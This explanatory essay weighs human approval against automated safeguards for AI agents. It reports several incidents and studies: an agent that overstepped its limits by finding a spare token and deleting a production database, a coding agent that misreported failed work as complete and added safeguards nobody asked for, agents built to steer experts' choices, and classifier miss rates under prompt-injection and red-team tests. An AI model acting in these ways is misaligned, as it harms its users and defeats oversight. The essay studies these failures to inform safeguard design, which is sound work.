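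*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly treats human oversight as a deliberate layer of safety around the task the AI system performs, and allows for further layers that oversee the first. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* lists human oversight among the key control measures, along with data governance and transparency. Process engineers would recognise both descriptions, since a protection layer can be worth including even if it is not the best one.

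The Act also uses "oversight" more broadly than the hierarchy would. Providers can meet Article 14 with measures they build into the system, measures the deployer carries out, or both, and the article gives neither kind priority. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces the Act's explanation of this duty, under which oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system has "in-built operational constraints" it cannot override. Such a constraint is an engineering control. A company could therefore describe both a spending cap and a clerk with an approve button as human oversight, although only the clerk's check depends on a person noticing a problem.

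The requirement is most specific for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the independent kind of double check that hospital investigators prefer, but it is still open to common-cause failure if both people look at the same blurred image. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

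### When the duties apply

Neither article applies to companies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI systems in regulated products, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028. The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to finish the standards that explain how to comply. A provider that follows them will be presumed to meet the Act's requirements, so the standards may determine in practice how much design work a company must do before it relies on human oversight.

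Two other parts of the Act, a ban on certain uses of AI and rules on the AI literacy of staff, have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Companies therefore already have duties at the top of the hierarchy, where the ban counts as elimination, and near the bottom, where literacy counts as training. The high-risk duties on design, control measures and human oversight do not apply yet.

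## Human approval and automated checks on AI agents compared

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic changed the default safeguard in Claude Code, its AI agent for programming. Until then, a new session began with the user approving the agent's actions one at a time. On Anthropic's individual and team plans, it now begins with an automated check that allows or blocks them. Anthropic had tested both safeguards on the same dangerous commands, so its results provide a direct comparison of a human safeguard with an engineered one.

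### How the two safeguards work

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the agent tries to run a command that deletes a folder. Under manual approval, the session stops until the programmer reads the command and allows or refuses it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the automated check as an option in March 2026, calls the manual setting "purposefully conservative" because every command and file change needs approval. The drawback is that programmers can't start a long task and leave it running unattended.

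In auto mode a second AI model, the classifier, takes the programmer's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the sequence:

1. Actions that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as reading a file, run without a check.
2. For the rest, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification cannot sway it.
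3. It gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, it considers the same material again at more length and may allow the action after all.
5. If the block stands, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The fourth step reduces needless blocks but misses more dangerous actions. In Anthropic's March tests, the quick answer alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second look, the check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. An engineer who sets a safety trip on a tank faces a similar choice, because a very sensitive trip shuts the plant down needlessly.

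Claude Code also lets users write fixed rules that block an action in every mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. These rules resemble the print shop's fan interlock because each one tests a condition that somebody stated in advance. The classifier, by contrast, has to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user's request covers it. Replacing the programmer with the classifier automates a safeguard but doesn't remove the hazard, since the agent can still delete the folder if the classifier allows it.

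On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. *PSA* (Hall, 2026), a notice on the news site 9to5Mac, reported the change on the day it took effect. Newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who answer many prompts to stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts that ask about a single action. That figure alone does not prove inattention, because most commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

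Anthropic compares it with how users respond when the agent presents a whole plan, which they reject 39% of the time. The difference suggests that people read plans more closely, but a programmer may reject a plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, so the 39% does not show that people notice danger in plans.

The ways people avoid the prompts are stronger evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions started with every prompt switched off, so even a careful user could not catch a problem at a prompt. 62% of users had either switched the prompts off at some time or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of these users may have been working in an isolated environment, where Anthropic considers this acceptable. The others were bypassing a safeguard because it slowed them down, as German machine operators do when they defeat a guard.

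*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, which is commonly called "YOLO mode". In 31 reports, the approval prompt did not tell the user what would happen. For instance, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

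In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners said they had given up reviewing approval prompts because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The study warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because people may approve only to keep working.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for what the testers knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands.

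Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The probability of failure on demand was therefore about 0.86 for a person and 0.11 for the classifier. Process engineers usually assume 0.1 for a trained operator, but an alarm alerts that operator to a problem, whereas a tester had to spot one bad prompt among many harmless ones.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed level. This supports the hierarchy's premise that engineered safeguards keep working when human attention fades. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that a test environment held nothing worth protecting.

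### What a person adds behind the classifier

A company could also use both safeguards, with a person approving whatever the classifier allows. Anthropic's counts show what the testers would have added in that role.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers refused 6 of those. Both safeguards together would therefore have missed 110 of 1,053 (10.4%), compared with 116 (11.0%) for the classifier alone. Adding human approval to the classifier would have caught about one more dangerous command in every 175 sessions. If each session has 50 prompts, a person would answer nearly 9,000 prompts for each extra catch. Adding the classifier to human approval would have helped far more, cutting the misses from 910 to 110.

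Testers and the classifier together did worse than multiplying their failure rates would predict. If their mistakes had been independent, testers would have refused the commands the classifier missed at their overall rate of 13.6%, or about 16 commands. They refused only 5.2% of those, compared with 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked. If every command was different, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1 time in 100.

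The most likely explanation is that commands the classifier rates as harmless often look harmless to a person too. The two safeguards share no sensor or maintenance crew, but the same commands are difficult for both. An engineer who treated the person's 13.6% as independent of the classifier would overestimate the benefit of the second check by more than a factor of two.

Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, which weakens the estimate. If the classifier repeatedly missed the same two or three commands, the 6 refusals are evidence about those commands but only weak evidence about human reviewers in general.

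People might do better if they saw fewer prompts. If testers had kept catching 17%, as they did early on, and their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 20 of the 116. In auto mode, users who see a prompt only after repeated blocks may also take it more seriously, but the experiment did not test this.

### How far to trust Anthropic's figures

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people leave the agent running for longer. It reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also designed the comparison and chose what to publish, so the size of the gap needs independent confirmation.

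The testers had no stake in the code, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a programmer who could delete their own employer's database. They still had some reason, because they knew somebody was evaluating them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying on artificial tasks and indirect measures, and this experiment is open to the same criticism.

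Even if real programmers refused four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only about 54%, well below the classifier's 89%. The finding that a person adds almost nothing to the classifier is less certain. At four times the testers' rate, programmers would catch 24 of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed, or about a fifth. That could make human checks worth the trouble for a firm where one mistake could do serious harm.

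Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its monitoring had flagged for review, using only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

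These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic does not say how often its monitoring flagged manual and automated sessions. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones. Serious unrequested harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automated ones, making the automated rate the higher one. Users also chose auto mode themselves at that time, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. A model that grades the sessions may also overlook the same things as the models it is grading.

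Two outside firms tested the check at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on a set of attacks, some of which Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agents with instructions hidden in material they read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. The second result is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded when the same models ran without it.

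The classifier did worse on the agent's own mistakes. For its March tests, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped what a user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All 52 actions had been refused by an employee or flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that went unnoticed.

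In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In the experiment with testers, the research firm had inserted a clearly dangerous command, so the classifier rarely had to judge consent.

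In March, Anthropic described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review such changes themselves. This advice is sensible if the reviewer reads the command, but Anthropic's own testers mostly did not. Anthropic has published no test of people reviewing only a few high-stakes changes.

### When the user's permission is unclear

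*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent test of auto mode. It used 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the permission were not. In an example from Anthropic's list of overreaches, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else.

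Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, lists four kinds of maintenance work that the prompts covered: deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. Ji and colleagues varied how precisely the user named the target, how much the action would affect and how risky the setting was. They compared auto mode's decision on each of 253 actions with the correct one, which an AI model had determined and people had verified.

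Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission (81.0%, 95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It blocked 22 of the 111 actions that were within the permission. More than a third of the 253 actions belonged to a category that auto mode allows without running the classifier. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the overreaches and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions.

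Ji and colleagues consider their 81% compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose hard cases and Anthropic's came from ordinary use. Their test also predates the changes Anthropic made over the summer. It measures how auto mode handles unclear permission, which is only part of what it does, and does not measure how often such cases arise.

Auto mode was compared with a correct answer, not with a human approver, so people might do no better. There is reason to expect a difference, though, because the user knows which job they meant, while the classifier has to infer it from a few messages. When the danger lies in a misunderstanding and not in the command itself, the user has information that is unavailable to any check on the agent's side.

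Whether people use that information depends on the prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show the raw text of one command on one line, which typically only technical users can judge. Even a technical user may not know whose job it is from the job number alone. Asking "delete job 4471, started by another user?" would draw on what the user knows.

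### Written rules and a fixed gate

Many software teams rely on a file of written rules that the agent reads when it starts work, rather than on a person or a classifier. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, tested how well such a file works as a safeguard. Four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) worked on 20 small programs with and without a 278-word rules file, and with their approval prompts switched off. Dhuri published his hypotheses and analysis code before the main run.

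Three of the agents also faced four temptations, each with an extra rule in the file. In the first, an approved route refused a request that a forbidden route would have accepted. The others were a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send a secret token to an outside address, and a software package that did not exist. For the first three, a gate between the agent and the service filtered requests using a fixed list of forbidden ones and no AI model.

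Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, three times without the rules and twice with them. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked them all. In 45 runs without a gate, in which the agents had a neutral file with no checkable rules, forbidden requests reached the service 7 times.

A mistake in Dhuri's script prevents the comparison he had planned. Every run with the rules file at these three boundaries took place behind the gate, so the study cannot show whether rules alone would have kept agents from crossing them. The difference between three attempts and two is too small to mean anything. The one hint that the file had an effect came from OpenCode, which used an access token it had found in the project in all 5 runs without the file. With the file, it tried to use one once, and the gate blocked it.

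The rules most clearly affected the quality of the work. Codex CLI's score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The agents were instructed to add a safeguard against repeated requests and also to do exactly what the task specified. Codex CLI added the safeguard where the tasks had not called for it, while the other agents followed the tasks. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex CLI reported the task complete although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests.

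Dhuri concludes that the file acted as advice. That fits the results, although each combination ran only once and he scored the work himself. It also fits the hierarchy of controls, which ranks rules below devices. Dhuri states that the gate's perfect record depended on someone being able to list the forbidden requests beforehand. That was not possible in Ji and colleagues' scenarios, because the same command was allowed for one job and forbidden for another.

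### Giving people more to go on

Better human review might handle the unclear permissions that fixed lists do not cover. In a study of 86 deployed agent systems cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74% already relied mainly on people to evaluate the agents' work. These reviewers often have more time and information than someone answering an approval prompt, but experiments with such reviewers are not very encouraging.

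*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the results rather than simply clicking through, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success in finding defects varied a great deal, so their confidence gave them no reason to look again when they had missed one.

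*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the record of an agent's steps. People missed small errors with large consequences when they used the standard display. They found errors faster and felt more confident with a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

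A study from outside software development shows how an agent can shape the judgement of the people who are supposed to check it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, asked experienced analysts to advise a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand an advice programme for farms. According to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax, 50 of them used Claude Code to handle the data. Four times, each had to choose between two reasonable methods, for example when deciding how to measure a farm's productivity.

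The analysts did not know that the researchers had instructed each agent to argue for one randomly chosen option without distorting the data. Analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agents had no influence. Among analysts who had already stated a preference, 60% changed their minds when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. In explaining their choices, 77% reused the agent's arguments, but only 15% credited them to the AI.

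Both options were defensible and the researchers had built the agents to persuade, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent's influence on the final advice was also weaker. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that 54% of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it and 36% when it did not, but the effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold after adjustment for the analysts' characteristics (one-sided p = 0.069). The study covered one task, and its sponsor makes the agent.

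The result still matters for anyone who counts a reviewer as an independent safeguard. Hospital investigators grade a double check higher when the second person calculates the dose without seeing the first answer. Anthropic applied the same idea by hiding the agent's explanations from its classifier, which did worse in the company's tests when it could read them. The analysts heard the agent's arguments before they decided, and a programmer who has spent an hour reading an agent's account of its work is in the same position when an approval prompt appears.

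## Whether the reasons for the ranking hold for AI decisions

The ranking suits the print shop's exhaust fan partly because an interlock can easily measure moving air and is much simpler than the press. Solvent vapour also does not adapt to evade the hood, and the apprentice who checks the fan is there only to catch a failure. These conditions may or may not hold for an AI system that makes decisions.

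Written out, the argument for applying the ranking to such a system has four premises:

1. People can specify the hazard, and a state in which it does no harm, before the system runs.
2. The safeguard is simpler than the system it guards and does not fail for the same reasons.
3. The hazard does not adapt to the safeguard.
4. The person is only a barrier against error.

If all four hold, the argument for preferring a device to a human overseer is as strong as in the print shop. Three examples help to test them. In the first, an AI model steers a drone that inspects a bridge, and a small separate program keeps the drone inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and angles at which it can fly safely. In the second, a coding agent works for a company that keeps its customers' records in a production database. In the third, a benefits office uses a system that can refuse claims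 for income support.

### Stating the safe limits in advance

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, from oversight, which mostly sets policy or reviews what has already happened. They argue that control works without a person only if someone has defined the limits beforehand, along with every situation in which they apply. Engineers can do this for an engine's fuel injection pump, which acts too fast for anyone to supervise. They consider such controls impossible to design if the setting changes or the system's scope of action is unbounded.

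The drone is a similar case to the fuel pump. Its designer can set a maximum height of 120 metres, and the program can refuse any command to climb higher. The safe state is harder to define, because landing at once is safe over a field but not over a motorway. The operating limits also cover only the drone itself, so the program will let it fly at a permitted height into the path of a rescue helicopter unless someone has planned for helicopters.

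Even a well-defined envelope depends on its sensors. The computers on an Airbus normally prevent the pilots from stalling it. When ice blocked the speed probes of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the stall protection stopped working. The surprised pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes as flawed the assumptions that automated systems will operate in predetermined conditions and that they will hand unusual cases to people. Flight 447's computers did hand over control, but the pilots were not prepared to take it.

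For the coding agent, the worst outcomes are easy to specify. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it hit a problem with login credentials. It then used an access token that PocketOS had intended for a limited function but that gave broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. A single request deleted the storage volume. This was a common-cause failure because the backups were on the same volume, and the most recent usable copy was months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental firms could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

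The agent's written rules prohibited destructive actions. In Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the founder complains that Railway's system had no confirmation step and did not check whether the volume held production data. A provider could build both checks, or delay every deletion by a day, without predicting why an agent might request a deletion. The safe state is also simple, since the volume stays where it is. A monitor could hardly have intervened within nine seconds.

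The benefits office can specify only part of its hazard. A program can compare a claimant's income with a threshold, but the law may also excuse a claimant who had "good reason" to miss an interview, and legislators leave such phrases open because they cannot list every reason. A drone can land and an agent can stop, but the office has no neutral state to fall back on, because a claimant whose case is on hold may be unable to pay the rent.

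An exact rule can also be wrong, even when a program applies it consistently. An Australian debt-recovery scheme nicknamed Robodebt spread people's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. People whose figures differed had to disprove the debt or repay it, including many with irregular work who had reported their income correctly. The government stopped relying on the averaging in 2019, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

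Santoro argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?* that designers can specify more than people assume. A counter-terrorism team learns nothing from a white van alone, but officers also notice where it is, when, and how somebody is driving it. Santoro says that if such cues are systematic enough to guide people, designers should build them into the model, which will apply them more consistently. A benefits office could likewise collect the reasons its officials accept and encode them. That would improve the system, but it still wouldn't cover a claimant with a reason that nobody had met before.

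### A simpler safeguard that fails independently

The drone's limiter can be a short program that engineers test exhaustively, but they can't test every response of the model that steers the drone. Whether the limiter and the model fail independently depends on their instruments. If both take the drone's height from the same satellite receiver, one bad signal makes both fail, just as one stuck sensor made both the tank's level control and its alarm fail. Giving the limiter an air-pressure sensor would remove this shared cause of failure.

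A permission check on the coding agent is equally simple, but a second AI model that judges the agent's actions is more complex, and its independence is doubtful. In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, recommends independent review by "a genuinely different model" and expects it to do as well as human review or better, but offers no measurements. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so having different makers is weak evidence that two models will make different mistakes.

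*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who left the programming and much of the technical review to agents. Adding another reviewing agent shifted part of her problem to judging what that agent had examined and what conclusions its findings could support. This is only one project, but engineers in process plants face the same difficulty, since they cannot credit a protection layer without knowing what it covers.

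In the benefits office, as with the wholesaler's forged invoice, a check is independent when it uses information from another source. A second model or an official who reads only the claimant's file will repeat any error in it, but an official who phones the claimant or a program that queries the employer's payroll might catch the error.

### Hazards that look for a way round

A probability of failure on demand assumes that nobody chooses the demands to defeat the device. Suppose a filter on an AI system misses 1 in 100 hostile requests. If an attacker tries 100 different wordings and each independently has that chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker can then reuse the wording that worked, so a safety calculation that used 0.01 would greatly understate the risk.

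Wind, like vapour under a hood, does not look for a way around a safeguard, so the premise holds for the drone unless somebody deliberately interferes with it, for instance by faking satellite signals. The premise fails for the coding agent even without an attacker. At PocketOS the agent met an obstacle and found another token, and in September 2026 the OpenAI agent found a way around a restriction. A designer who guards one route to the database therefore has to find and guard the others too.

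In the benefits office, people adapt. Fraudsters learn which answers the system accepts, and officials with a target to meet may learn which category avoids a query. But fraudsters can also deceive officials, and the analysts in Anthropic's study mostly followed whichever option their agent had been built to argue for.

Adaptation therefore gives no general reason to prefer a person to a device. It weakens every safeguard that leaves the hazard in place, which strengthens the case for elimination. An agent that cannot reach production data gains nothing by finding a spare token. The operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* kept production data out of her agents' reach and decided herself what entered production.

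### What else the person is there for

A person who oversees an AI system may have to answer for its decisions, hear appeals from people affected by them, or change the system's goals, and a device that catches every error does none of these things. The apprentice has no similar role, since nobody needs their view on whether the shop should be printing at all.

*Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) distinguishes evidence that an action is correct from permission to take it, since "a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make". A coding agent might be right that a database is obsolete, but the decision to delete it still belongs to the company that promised customers it would keep their records.

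A person can do all this before the drone takes off, by choosing the mission and accepting responsibility for it. McDermid at the University of York describes this as control through the decision to deploy. The owner of a coding agent has to take responsibility more often, whenever changes reach customers, but not for every command.

The benefits office needs all three during ordinary operation. A refused claimant wants reasons and a chance to put their case to somebody who can change the result. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, the EU's data protection law restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and regulators require any human reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the data. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists an overseer's tasks as including both spotting wrong outputs and making judgements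 about justice and fairness. Those judgements would still be necessary if the system were more accurate.

Santoro argues instead that the balance between efficiency, fairness and harm is a policy choice, which needs democratic accountability when designers build the system. If an official overrides a police dispatch system to send more officers to one neighbourhood, another neighbourhood gets fewer. In a benefits office, two officials with different ideas of a good reason will treat similar claimants differently. This is a strong objection to leaving value judgements to individual reviewers, but a weaker one to appeals, where the question is whether a general rule fits one person's circumstances, and where legislators can learn from a run of successful appeals that the rule is wrong.

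There is also a political reason to want people who can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that human officials interpret the law with discretion and that human security forces can question or refuse orders. Programs could apply a cruel rule to 100,000 claimants overnight without any official agreeing to carry it out.

### The case for replacing reviewers

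Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. Palmer compares this with requiring a person to review each AI decision before it takes effect. Such review limits the AI to human speed and does little about its distinctive danger of repeating the same error at scale. Palmer prefers tests before deployment, live monitoring and circuit breakers, which halt a system that misbehaves.

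The reviewers' record supports this. Most of Anthropic's testers approved plainly dangerous commands, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of approval fatigue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of ways AI could cause catastrophe, sets much the same conditions for reviewers as McDermid and adds that they must be able to refuse in practice. Few of the approval prompts that reviewers see meet all of these conditions.

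A high volume of decisions can make meaningful review impossible. Suppose the benefits office handles 1,000 claims a day and has five officials who each spend seven hours reviewing the system's decisions. Together they have 2,100 minutes, or about two minutes per claim, which leaves little time to read the file. The EDPS accepts that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and says it should not be used to deflect accountability.

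Palmer would still keep a human "who can hear the person and change the outcome" for the few decisions that seriously affect an individual. A refusal of income support is such a decision, so even his argument for transfer does not extend to the third example.

### The liability sink

If devices do most of the work and a person stays on to sign off, that person can end up with the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person to the part of a car that absorbs a crash, except that the harm to the person protects the technology's reputation.

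One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and somebody had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generators, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline put the main blame on human error. Elish objects that the coverage overlooked the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter, though she does not deny that the operators made mistakes. The accident also gives some support to the other side, because the automatic pumps were working correctly until the operators shut them off.

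The driver's seat of a self-driving car is another such position. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the system, was streaming a television programme. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, attributes this to vigilance decrement, the loss of attention that comes with watching a system that rarely fails. Uber settled with the pedestrian's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

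Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, explain why English law can have the same effect on doctors. Suppose a doctor accepts a program's recommendation to start a patient on insulin, perhaps without knowing that the program is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. If the patient is harmed, suing the software company means finding and proving a defect in an opaque program, and software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product under the relevant Act. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The doctor's employer usually pays, but only after a finding that the doctor was at fault.

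Holding the clinician responsible weakens the developer's motive to improve the program. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* makes this argument and also gives the opposing one, that the clinician is rightly the final decision-maker and so should bear the responsibility. Patients do benefit from having one identifiable person who must think before acting, but responsibility can only make doctors more careful about things they can check.

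The complaint resembles the burden reading of the hierarchy, because a reviewer with a button but no information has to make up for a hazard that somebody else created. A better device, the ranking's usual remedy, would help, but the organisation could also give the reviewer real control. If it does neither, more automation makes matters worse, because it reduces the reviewer's influence without reducing their liability.

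Their skill may shrink as well, as McDermid warned of drivers. The World Economic Forum article describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may get worse at noticing a missing clause. In older flight-simulator studies, pilots made errors about 55% of the time in scenarios where the automation was wrong, although they had the information to check it. Those studies measured reliance on automation, not the loss of skill over years, so the lawyer's decline remains a plausible guess. The article proposes that overseers regularly work without the system, as pilots do without the autopilot. This practice costs money every year, and an office that compares a person with a device should add that cost to the device's price if it still expects the person to take over when the device fails.

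### Fewer decisions, with time and authority

Several authors prefer redesigning oversight to ranking it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides it into three layers. In real time, a radiologist might correct an AI report on one patient. At the systemic layer, developers review many reports together and retrain a model whose accuracy is slipping. At the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Developers may easily spot a pattern that the radiologist cannot see, such as unequal treatment of two groups. The hierarchy would class all three layers as administrative controls, without distinguishing which errors each can catch.

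The benefits office could apply this with the staff it has. Suppose the system proposes to refuse 150 of the day's 1,000 claims. If it may grant the other 850 by itself but can never issue a refusal, the officials have 14 minutes for each proposed refusal instead of two, which is enough to read the file and phone some of the claimants. This eliminates automatic refusals but allows some wrong payments, which the office could look for by checking samples.

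The office could instead let the system refuse claims and rely on appeals, which Manheim and Homewood class as oversight after the fact. If 15 of the 150 daily refusals are wrong, one in five of those claimants appeals, and every appeal succeeds, the office corrects three errors and leaves twelve. Palmer criticises a 2025 resolution by the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of privacy regulators, for saying that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them. The regulators are right about refused claimants, because those least able to cope with a refusal may also be the least able to appeal it.

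Lawton and colleagues propose that the system predict the results of each treatment instead of recommending insulin. The doctor and patient would then discuss the predictions and choose. Holding the doctor responsible is fairer under this arrangement because the doctor helps make the decision rather than just accepting an answer. The software company would still be responsible for wrong predictions.

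The change is limited because the designers still choose which treatments and results the system displays. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that proposes the options can gain real authority while managers still approve the decisions. Managers keep more real authority if they can ask for options the system did not propose.

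### How authority can drift

Remedies usually arrive one at a time, each in answer to a particular failure. A benefits office might adopt these over several years.

| Problem | Remedy | What officials stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide similar claims differently | The system recommends a decision, and officials must justify departing from it | Forming their own view first |
| Claimants wait too long | The system grants simple claims | Seeing ordinary claims |
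| Reviewers approve nearly every refusal | A second model checks refusals | Reading refusals |
| Appeals take months | A model drafts the appeal decisions | Hearing claimants |

Every row has a good reason, and most replace inconsistent human attention with a device, as the hierarchy recommends. By the end, officials hold the same formal powers as before, but none of them knows the work well enough to use those powers, and the system runs the office although nobody decided that it should.

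Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen to whole societies. They think institutions serve people partly because voters and consumers steer them, and partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems do the work and produce the tax revenue, other states may also become less responsive. Governments would have ordinary reasons to automate, since AI systems work without rest, cost less over time and do not challenge orders out of conviction. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could permanently lose influence and perhaps die out. That conclusion rests on a long chain of predictions, whereas the drift in the benefits office requires only that managers solve one problem at a time.

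Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, strike and vote, so a trend can branch or reverse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. This is a good reason to doubt that the drift is irreversible, although Jedlička's historical parallels are, by his own account, mainly illustrative. The argument is weaker within a single office, where claimants may not know that the officials have stopped reading. Robodebt ran for years before public pressure and lawsuits stopped it.

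A defender of the hierarchy could also answer that every remedy in the table starts in the middle of the ranking, by automating a safeguard. Starting at the top, with elimination, would mean first asking whether the system should have the power to refuse claims at all. Elimination limits what an organisation delegates, so on this reading the doctrine protects human authority, and the drift comes from skipping its first step.

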